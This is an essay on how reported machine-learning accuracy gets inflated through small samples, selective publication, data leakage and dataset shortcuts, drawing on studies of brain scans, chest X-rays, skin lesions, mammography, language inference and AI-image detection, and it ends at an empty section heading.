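The scans came from the 2018 Predictive Analytics Competition, in which 49 teams tried to tell depressed people from healthy ones. The organisers released 1,792 scans for training and held back 448 for testing. According to Flint and colleagues, the teams reached 60% to 65% accuracy, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

The organisers ranked the teams by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The winners correctly identified 53% of the patients and 77% of the healthy people, which averages to 65%. With 273 patients and 175 healthy people in the test set, the margin of error is about four points either way. That is too wide to settle the order of the top five teams, who all scored between 63% and 65%, but 80% is far outside it. The best of 49 scores is also probably partly due to luck, so the winners' true balanced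 accuracy is more likely below 65% than above it.

Even an accuracy in the low sixties may overstate what the scans reveal about depression. In Flint and colleagues' balanced sample, one scanner was used for 512 of the healthy people but only 285 of the patients. Labelling everyone from that scanner healthy and everyone else depressed would be right 62% of the time. Flint and colleagues found that the mixture of scanners in a training sample explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, but this does not show whether the classifier could recognise the scanner from the image.

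### How selection turns symmetric error into a bias

Suppose that many research groups each build a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%, and that journals accept a result only if guessing would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. Binomial probabilities then give the following averages.

| Test examples | Lowest acceptable accuracy | Share of studies that qualify | Average accuracy in print |
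|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 15% | 78% |
| 100 | 59% | 70% | 63.5% |
| 500 | 54% | nearly 100% | 61% |

A reader of these journals would see accuracy fall by 17 points as study size increased, even though every classifier was equally good and every group analysed its data correctly. Small studies need a higher accuracy to be published, and their scores vary more, so some reach it by chance.

The errors in real studies are often larger than the binomial formula predicts. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found that cross-validation on brain-imaging data gave accuracy estimates at least 10 points too high in 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. He got similar errors from simulated data with 100 samples, where the binomial formula gives about 7 points. Cross-validation adds variation because it trains a new classifier for each portion of the data, and related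 brain scans reduce the effective sample size. Researchers who estimate the error from the spread between portions will underestimate it further, because the training sets overlap. Varoquaux found a median sample size of 89 across 642 published brain-imaging studies.

Selection can also happen before anybody submits a paper. Varoquaux took recordings of one person's brain activity while the person looked at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no analysis should have beaten 50%. He then ran nearly 50 ordinary variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the variants scored between 44% and 52%, but with only four sessions, the best reached 71%. A researcher with the smaller dataset who tried several variants and reported the best would have had a publishable result even though there was no real effect.

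Vieira and colleagues show how much selective reporting could inflate accuracy in studies of real patients. They combined four algorithms with three ways of measuring brain anatomy at each of five hospitals or research centres, and the 60 accuracies ranged from 40.8% to 70.5%. They point out that if they had reported only the highest, their results would have looked much like those in the earlier literature.

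Vieira and colleagues checked that literature for selective publication using a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its size. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the overall average. The plot was lopsided towards high accuracies, more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.013). An earlier meta-analysis that pooled several kinds of brain imaging had found no such asymmetry. Leakage in small studies, or patients who were easier to classify, would also tilt the plot towards high accuracies, which weakens the asymmetry as evidence of selection.

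### Correcting the published record

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to work backwards from published accuracies to the accuracy a field could honestly expect. In their model, the average published accuracy at sample size n is

> A + αnᵝ + ζ/√n + σ × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

A is the accuracy that classifiers would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the next term is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows. The term ζ/√n is the bias from reusing test examples during development. The last term is the effect of selection, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and z is the number of standard deviations between the expected score and the lowest publishable one. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left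 of z.

Nobody knows the lowest publishable score, so Saidi and colleagues use the lowest published accuracy near each sample size. They then look for parameters that reproduce the mean and variance of the published accuracies. The method came close to the right answer on simulated literatures, where they knew what it was.

Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A for real literatures with the results of later, larger studies. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimated 88% (95% interval 84% to 96%), and a study of 85,721 samples reported 91%. For schizophrenia, they estimated 73% (70% to 81%), and a study of 1,100 reported 80%. For autism, they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a study of 1,026 reached only 75%. They suggest that the classifier in the autism study had room for improvement. It seems at least as likely that their correction did not remove all of the optimism. Their model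 also has no term for differences between the patients in small and large studies, so any decline caused by those differences would be counted as overfitting or selection.

### Leakage from the test examples

Selective publication inflates a literature without inflating the average study. Leakage inflates the studies themselves, including those that nobody publishes.

A common way for test data to leak into training is through feature selection, the choice of which measurements a classifier may use. A brain scan gives tens of thousands of measurements, and researchers often keep only those that differ most between patients and healthy people. If they make this choice on the whole dataset and cross-validate afterwards, the test examples have already influenced it. Some measurements will differ between the groups purely by chance, and the test examples will contain the same chance differences,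 which are larger in smaller samples.

Vabalas and colleagues measured the effect using random noise, where true accuracy is 50%. They generated 50 meaningless features for samples of 20 to 1,000 and had the algorithm keep the most promising ones. When they selected features and tuned settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still visibly above 50% at 1,000. Accuracy stayed close to 50% at every sample size when they kept a separate test set from the start or used nested cross-validation, which repeats the selection and tuning from scratch within each training portion.

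Vabalas and colleagues also moved tuning and feature selection inside the loop one at a time. Moving only the feature selection removed most of the bias, while moving only the tuning left accuracy significantly above 50% at every sample size. They acknowledge that the relative effects of the two steps could differ in studies that rely less on feature selection.

Leakage can make reported accuracy fall with sample size when it should rise. When Vabalas and colleagues made ten of the 50 features informative, accuracy under nested cross-validation rose with sample size, as expected, and levelled off at about 77% with 700 examples. The leaky procedure did not produce this curve, and below 60 examples it often gave perfect scores. Flint and colleagues' main experiments involved no feature selection, which is consistent with their small samples showing no upward drift in average accuracy.

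The conditions for inflated accuracy persist in recent work. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviewed 25 studies published since 2015 that combined several kinds of data, such as brain scans and heart rate. Most had fewer than 100 participants, and researchers had often selected features before splitting the data. Several studies reported accuracies above 80%. The review did not pool the results, so it does not establish how strongly accuracy still falls with sample size.

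### Are small samples easier to classify?

Hugo Schnack and René Kahn proposed in 2016 that small samples tend to be more homogeneous, an explanation that Vieira et al. and Flint et al. also discuss. Researchers who need 40 patients can recruit them all from one clinic, at similar ages and with clear-cut symptoms, but researchers who need 1,000 have to relax their criteria. The patients in the small study may then share a pattern that the larger sample lacks, so the high accuracy would be correct for the source distribution but not for patients in general.

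Flint and colleagues object that their random samples were no more homogeneous than the full dataset and still produced very high scores, as did a dummy classifier that ignored patient data. High scores can therefore arise without homogeneity, but the experiment can't rule out that homogeneity contributes to them in real small studies, because random sampling removes it by design.

Varoquaux mentions a study of autism, a very varied condition, in which pooling scans from several sites improved prediction. This counts somewhat against the homogeneity explanation, although pooling also provides more training data, which could outweigh the added variety. The results of Vieira and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the homogeneity explanation. Each of their five samples came from a single site, with patients and healthy people of similar age and the same balance of sexes, yet accuracy under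 nested cross-validation was still about 70% at best. But these samples had 142 to 222 participants, which made them larger than most in the earlier literature and perhaps more varied.

Testing a small study's classifier on new patients from the same clinic, recruited under the same rules, would help separate the explanations. If the original score was high because of luck or leakage, accuracy should fall. If the clinic's patients are easier to classify, accuracy should stay high at that clinic and fall only at others. Repeating the original analysis with feature selection inside the cross-validation loop would isolate the effect of leakage, since the patients stay the same. Comparing small studies with studies whose authors committed to publish before seeing their results would reveal selective publication.

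Researchers could also test the homogeneity explanation directly on a large dataset by drawing some samples of 50 at random and others from a single scanner and a narrow age range, then comparing the same algorithm's average accuracy on both. Flint and colleagues carried out the random-sampling half of this experiment, and their dataset includes each participant's age and scanner.

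## What do classifiers learn from the way a dataset was made?

Researchers who collect photographs of cars decide where to look, which pictures to keep and what counts as a car. Their decisions leave regularities in the collection that have nothing to do with cars, and a classifier can learn them. Torralba and Efros (2011) demonstrated this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets, trained a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from, and tested it on 300 new images from each. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would be right 8% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

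Some of this is unsurprising, since some datasets contained city streets and others countryside or single objects. Torralba and Efros repeated the experiment using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier named the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe other objects often hid part of the car.

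They also measured how well classifiers worked outside their training dataset. The metric was average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. A random ranking would score about 5%, because each test had 50 images with cars and 1,000 without.

| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% |
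| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

A single row is hard to interpret because some datasets are easier than others. PASCAL's small loss is partly due to easy images in Caltech-101 and MSRC. When the task was to find people, classifiers trained on PASCAL or ImageNet scored higher on other datasets than on their own. The bottom row avoids this problem because each dataset serves as the test set equally often in both averages. Differences in difficulty therefore cancel out, and the fall from 53.4% to 27.5% reflects the mismatch between datasets.

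Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from where collectors look for images, since a keyword search finds different pictures from a walk through a city. Capture bias arises because photographers tend to frame a given object in similar ways. Category bias arises when labellers define categories differently, so two labellers might call the same thing "grass" and "lawn". Negative-set bias comes from the images without the object. If a car dataset has no boats among its negatives, a classifier trained on it may not learn to tell cars from boats. To measure negative-set bias, Torralba and Efros tested classifiers on each dataset's own cars or people, but with negatives from all six datasets. Performance fell by about 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL.

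### Web-scale collections

Newer image collections are far larger and more varied, but classifiers can still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC (100 million images from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million from the web) and DataComp (a billion from a web archive). A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on 100 images each, although they could browse labelled training images without a time limit.

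To check that the network was not simply memorising images, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small sets of training images, but on new images it did no better than guessing. The 84.7% must therefore come from real differences between the collections. Collections made in similar ways were harder to separate. Accuracy fell to 62.8% for CC, DataComp and LAION, the last two of which come from the same web archive.

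In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated those differences by removing most of the information from each image and training a new classifier on what was left. They trained their classifiers for less time than Liu and He did, so accuracy on whole images was slightly lower.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.0% |
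| Fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| A one-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The percentages show that no single kind of information is necessary to identify a photograph's source. Average colour alone is enough to do better than guessing, for example, because YFCC's photographs are darker on average than the others. Several kinds of information can identify the same source, so the percentages are not separate shares of the 82%.

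### Differences in content or in image size?

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that much of the accuracy comes from the images' original size. Software shrinks or enlarges each image to a standard size, here 224 by 224 pixels, before a network receives it. This leaves faint traces that depend on the original dimensions, and the collections differ in their typical dimensions. Liu and He had blurred the images and added noise to rule out technical cues, and accuracy stayed above 75%. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that traces of resizing can survive that treatment.

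They tested this by training three networks to name the source of photographs, then giving them computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common, and about half of the 640-by-640 textures to CC, where that size is more common. The networks had clearly learned to use image size, but the experiment doesn't show how much they relied on it when an image also had content.

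In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%, though some of this fall may be due to lost detail rather than weaker traces. They also trained networks on the difference between each photograph and a copy resized to 224 by 224 pixels and back. Accuracy was 88% to 89%, which they attribute to the traces. But the difference images also retain the edges and fine texture of objects, so they still contain information about content.

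To measure differences in content alone, they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels that gives similar outputs for pictures of similar things. They sorted its outputs into three groups without using the source labels, then matched the groups to the collections in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. That accuracy was 46.95%, which they call near chance, although it is nearly 14 points higher. They also describe what the pictures in each group have in common: people and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC.

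Clustering can also miss real differences, because it follows the largest divisions in the data. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, and only the dogs in one collection wear collars. Clustering the images into two groups would separate dogs from cars and identify the source no better than guessing. A classifier that used collars to identify the source would be right for every dog and half the cars, for 75% accuracy.

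A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 outputs reached 66.9%, but some of that could come from traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that such a classifier could tell photographs from artificially sharpened enlargements of them 77% of the time, whereas clustering could not separate them at all. Captions are better evidence of differences in content, because a one-sentence caption is unlikely to retain much trace of resizing. Zeng and colleagues could still identify the source from captions 63.8% of the time. The collections therefore seem to differ substantially in both content and image size.

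Image size is a superficial difference, but it can cause a classifier to fail on new data. If most pictures of one category are small and most pictures of another are large, a classifier can use size instead of the objects to tell the categories apart. A classifier can also identify perfectly which dataset an image came from without doing worse at its main task, as long as the source is unrelated to the label.

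### Why training produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not elsewhere, and is not what the classifier is meant to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A common example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so it can do well by using the ground as its cue, but it then mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any training set, and that developers have limited control over which one the training algorithm finds.

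Training can favour the wrong feature. Suppose hospitals A and B each have equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, and one of their scanners leaves a mark in the corner of the image. In hospital A, the mark matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients, because that scanner serves the ward where most of the diseased patients are. In hospital B, it matches for only 50%. A classifier that uses only the mark would therefore be 95% accurate in hospital A but no better than guessing in hospital B.

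Now add a genuine sign of disease, such as a shadow on the lung, which agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of patients in both hospitals. Assume that among patients with the same diagnosis, the shadow and the mark are unrelated. Logistic regression, a simple training method, gives each feature a weight and adds the weighted features together. Let x be +1 if a feature points to disease and −1 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. If the weights start at zero, the first training step changes each of them in proportion to

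> average of (y − ½)x = (share of patients where the feature agrees − share where it disagrees)/2

This is 0.45 for the mark and 0.30 for the shadow, so the weight on the mark grows faster. The formula doesn't take into account whether a feature is related to the disease.

With plenty of data from hospital A, the final weights are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for the mark and ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4, for the shadow. The mark outweighs the shadow whenever the two disagree, so the classifier makes the same decisions as one that uses only the mark. It is 95% accurate in hospital A and 50% accurate in hospital B, while a classifier that used only the shadow would be 80% accurate in both. Following the mark is the most accurate rule for hospital A, so this result does not mean that training malfunctioned.

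An internal test cannot reveal the problem, because the mark also matches the diagnosis in 95% of the held-out images from hospital A. The classifier mislabels the other 5%, but a tester would have to know about the mark to examine those images separately.

Adding training images from hospital B helps only if they make up more than a third of the training set. The mark then agrees with the diagnosis in less than 80% of the images, and the classifier relies more on the shadow. With 10% from hospital B, the mark would still agree in 90.5% of the images, and the classifier would keep relying on it.

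The association is strongest when each class has its own source. If every diseased patient comes from one hospital and every healthy person from another, any trace of the hospital predicts the label perfectly. The start-up that compared older patients with student blood donors had this problem. Small classes are also at risk because a single clinic, camera or annotator can supply the whole class. Small datasets contain chance associations, but these usually disappear in held-out examples, so a reasonably large internal test will expose them. A shortcut created by the collection process persists because the same association is in both the training set and the test set.

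Deciding what counts as a shortcut takes some judgement. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang reviewed machine-learning papers and found that very few used this definition. Researchers instead objected to a feature because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or could cause harm. These criteria can conflict. The brightness of the night sky doesn't cause tides, but it could help predict them because both depend on the moon.

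### Shortcuts in medical images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were public, so researchers often combined them with X-rays of other people from different hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained networks on datasets of this kind. The AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Lettering near the edges of the images was among the parts that most influenced the networks.

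*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a study by Majeed and colleagues, who tested 12 standard networks and one of their own on public COVID-19 X-rays. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the networks' output centred on the lungs in only a few cases. Many highlighted lettering, and some highlighted areas outside the body.

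In dermatology, the shortcut can come from doctors, who often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained to recognise melanoma on images of the same moles with and without this ink. Of 107 benign moles, the network wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it, so specificity fell from 84% to 46%. It detected all 23 melanomas with ink and 22 without, so a test on melanomas alone would have made the ink look helpful.

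In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied whether adding cancer cases from elsewhere would improve a classifier for a Canadian breast screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare. A classifier trained only on the programme's mammograms had an AUC of 0.737. They then added abnormal cases from two public datasets, one Chinese and one of digitised film, to the training data and tested on the same Canadian patients.

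| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| With digitised film cases | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

A classifier trained to identify the source of each exam reached an average AUC of 0.9998, although all the images had gone through identical preprocessing. The paper suggests that the source gave the screening classifier an easier signal than the subtle appearance of early cancer. This is plausible because all the added cases were abnormal, so every exam from an outside source had a positive label in training.

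Another of their results counts against this explanation. They tested the classifier trained with Chinese cases on a mixed set, in which all the normal exams were Canadian but some of the abnormal ones were Chinese. A classifier that relied on the source should have ranked nearly every Chinese case above the normal exams, which would have raised the AUC sharply, but the AUC was only 0.653. A classifier relying on the source could have scored that low only if Chinese cases made up about 3% of the abnormal exams.

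A simpler explanation is that the foreign cancers were mostly obvious ones and heavily outnumbered the Canadian ones in training, so the classifier became worse at recognising subtle findings. Adding normal exams from the foreign sources would help decide between the explanations, because the source would then no longer predict the label. However, neither public dataset contains normal screening exams. The study is therefore strong evidence that a mammogram's source can be identified from the image, but only weak evidence that the screening classifier used this information.

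### Shortcuts in text and in generated images

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one new sentence for each of these three relations. They often contradicted the original by adding words such as "nobody" or "no". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that received only the second sentence. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset, while guessing would be right about a third of the time.

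*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a different cue, word overlap. In ordinary inference datasets, if all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the first usually implies the second. The paper's HANS test set contains many pairs for which this is false. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT, a leading language model at the time, was more than 80% accurate on MultiNLI, one such dataset, but less than 20% accurate on the HANS pairs without an implication, where guessing would have given 50%.

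File formats can also reveal the label. The GenImage dataset tests whether a classifier can distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fake or JPEG?* that GenImage's real photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail, while its generated images are PNG files, which discard none. They found a similar difference in five other datasets. A classifier trained on such a dataset can get a high score by detecting JPEG compression.

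Grommelt and colleagues first compressed GenImage's generated images, and the classifiers began to label many of them real. This result alone was ambiguous, because compression could also have destroyed traces left by the image generators. They therefore took uncompressed photographs of real faces from another dataset and tested them on a classifier trained to detect Midjourney images. It labelled 80.5% of the photographs real when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. These photographs had no generator traces to destroy, so the classifier must have been treating compression as a sign that an image was real.

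The classifiers also used image size. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, whereas the real photographs vary in size. After removing the difference in compression, Grommelt and colleagues found that the classifiers made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. This fits Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing doesn't remove the effect of the original dimensions.

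Removing both cues from the training data raised accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points for two standard networks. The shortcuts had therefore inflated the score and also kept the networks from learning features that worked better on new generators. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) checks for the problem in another way, by reporting results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. Detecting JPEG compression can't help a classifier on the uncompressed ones.

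### How to test for shortcuts

The simplest test is to remove everything relevant from the input and see whether a classifier can still predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues did this by withholding the first sentence. Erukude and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the background of every image and trained a network on the patches alone. On Yale Faces B, which contains portraits taken under controlled conditions, the network identified the person from an apparently blank corner 87.8% of the time, against 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, which contains endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.8%, against 12.5% for guessing.

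A high score on blank patches shows that something irrelevant can predict the label, but not that a classifier trained on whole images relies on it. A score near chance doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, one hospital's scanner may produce sharper images of the lungs than another's, and a blank corner would not show the difference. For images with no blank background, Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole image in ways that affect the visible content and the background signal differently, then comparing the resulting accuracies.

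Testers can also use occlusion, which means covering one part of an image at a time and recording how much the classifier's output changes. Heat maps estimate something similar without covering anything. Both help find a cue with a definite location, such as lettering on an X-ray, but they are much less useful for compression or traces of resizing, which affect the whole image. Covering one cue also may not change the output if another cue gives the same information. Even when the lungs are the most influential region, the classifier may be responding to the scanner's brightness setting and not to disease.

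Counterfactual edits give more direct evidence. The tester changes only the suspected cue, leaves the correct label the same, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Examples include comparing moles with and without ink and compressing real photographs. The edit must not alter anything else that matters, which is why Grommelt and colleagues needed real photographs as well as generated ones. The method also requires someone to suspect the cue first.

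A dataset audit can search for candidates before anyone trains the final classifier. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed an audit called G-AUDIT, which uses the same two measures as *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images. The audit examines each recorded attribute, A, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. Its utility is the amount of information that it gives about the label, Y:

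> utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured here in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the two-hospital example, the mark has a utility of 0.71 bits in hospital A and the shadow 0.28. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their figures for chance agreement.)

Detectability measures how well a separate network can recover the attribute from the image. A classifier can exploit an attribute only if it is detectable in the image, so attributes that score high on both measures pose the greatest risk. If an attribute is related to the disease, however, a network might recover it just by diagnosing the disease. Where the label affects the image, as disease does, the audit therefore trains separate networks on diseased and healthy cases, so that diagnosis cannot help them recover the attribute.

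Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
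| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original dimensions probably indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. The network could recover the dimensions even though all the images were the same size when they reached it. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the attributes with the highest risk.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They planted an artificial mark in the training images and varied how strongly it predicted the label. They then tested the classifiers on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utility they had measured for year and image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its original relation to the label. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and its relation to the label was completely reversed.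 In a real clinic, the relation between image size and diagnosis would be more likely to weaken than to reverse.

High scores on both measures don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because a genuine symptom would also score high on both. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are legitimate. The audit also cannot assess attributes that nobody recorded, such as the presence of ink on the skin in the skin-lesion audit.

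## How far does accuracy fall on data from another source?

When the source of the data changes, a classifier can lose from a point or two of accuracy to nearly all of its ability to tell the categories apart. How much of that loss a test reveals depends on what the tester kept separate between the training and test sets.

### What training and test data still share

| What the tester keeps apart | What the two sets may still share |
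|---|---|
| Individual examples | Patients or speakers, dates, sites |
| Whole patients or speakers | Dates, sites |
| Earlier and later dates | Sites, and patients who come back |
| Whole sites or datasets | Labelling methods, duplicates, kinds of case |

A random split by example is the weakest test because it puts related examples in both the training and test sets. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four per patient. Suppose a random fifth of such images goes into the test set. For a test image from a patient with four images, the probability that the other three are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In more than 99% of such cases, the classifier has trained on another image of the same patient.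 It can learn the shape of the ribs or an old pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis that went with them. Similarly, a classifier meant to detect an illness from speech can learn to recognise the speaker.

Splitting by patient or speaker prevents this leak but still mixes dates. If a hospital replaces a scanner in June, the training and test sets will both contain patients from before and after the change, so the classifier trains on the same conditions it is tested on. It would not have that advantage in real use, where the data it labels always comes after the data it learned from. Testing only on later patients removes the advantage, provided the tester also excludes returning patients who were in the training set.

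When a classifier is tested on later patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, those patients still lie on the same tables, and the same staff write up their results. Holding out all the data from one hospital removes these similarities between the training and test data. Repeating this for each hospital is called leave-one-source-out testing.

Datasets from separate sites can still share labelling errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared four collections of X-rays, two of which were labelled by the same program from radiologists' reports. In one example, the program labelled a patient as having pneumonia although the radiologist had reported no sign of it. A classifier that learns to reproduce such mistakes can be marked correct for them in both collections.

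### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Zech and colleagues combined 158,323 X-rays from three institutions for a simulated pneumonia screening task. They trained neural networks on several groups of patients and tested them on held-out patients and on patients from outside hospitals. The results varied between sites. Later studies have used more datasets and more kinds of network.

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven common image networks on each of four public collections. CheXpert comes from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They split each collection by patient, kept only images taken from one angle, and used six labels found in all four: no finding, pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer and fluid around the lung. They then tested each network on its own collection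 and on the other three. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the six labels and the seven networks.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The internal scores, in bold, average 0.88 and the external ones 0.63. Each collection is the test set equally often in both averages, so the 0.25 drop cannot be due to some collections being easier than others. Of the 84 external scores for individual networks, 12 were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

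Internal scores were a poor guide to which networks would fail on data from another source. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, had internal AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875. On PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed throughout, so the difference may come from the network's design or from chance variation in one training run.

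Part of the average fall probably comes from the labels, because a network could classify an unfamiliar X-ray correctly and still be marked wrong. All four collections relied at least partly on software to extract labels from reports, and two radiologists who checked a sample from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR often disagreed with those labels. The categories also do not match exactly, since "lung cancer" meant any lung lesion in two of the collections and any mass or nodule in the other two.

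Another study also gives reason to doubt that networks trained in Boston do no better than chance at Stanford. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and tested it on CheXpert, from Stanford. Its AUC was 0.73, while Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same pair. In the opposite direction, Ong Ly and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77, and Rafferty and Rajan report between 0.56 and 0.70.

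The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Ong Ly and colleagues tested five findings, only two of which were among Rafferty and Rajan's six labels. They also had about ten times as many images from MIMIC-CXR, because Rafferty and Rajan discarded most of theirs to balance the classes and fix the viewing angle. Both studies used the same hospitals, so a large part of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 must come from how the researchers prepared the data and trained the networks. Neither figure can therefore be treated as the effect of moving a classifier from Boston to Stanford.

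### Two ways to measure a fall

Some classifiers travel well. Ridley, in *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, describes a study by Ian Pan and colleagues, who trained networks to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. They used the NIH collection and another from Rhode Island Hospital. These are the AUCs for one of their two network designs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Rhode Island |
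|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The network trained on NIH data scored higher on Rhode Island images than on NIH images (top row), because the Rhode Island images were easier, but it scored lower on them than a network trained in Rhode Island (right-hand column). A hospital can use the row comparison to see how the advertised score will change on its own images, and the column comparison to see how much performance is lost by not training on local data. Pan and colleagues used the column comparison and reported losses of 3.6% to 5.2% of the local network's AUC. Their task was simpler than naming a disease, which may partly explain the small losses.

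*A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and reports that performance fell by 10% to 25% on unseen populations. The review included only studies that explicitly dealt with shifts between populations. Researchers whose classifier transferred well had less reason to write such a paper, so the range probably overstates the typical fall. The review also found that few of the studies used standardised external test sets.

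### Thirteen medical datasets and a corrected estimate

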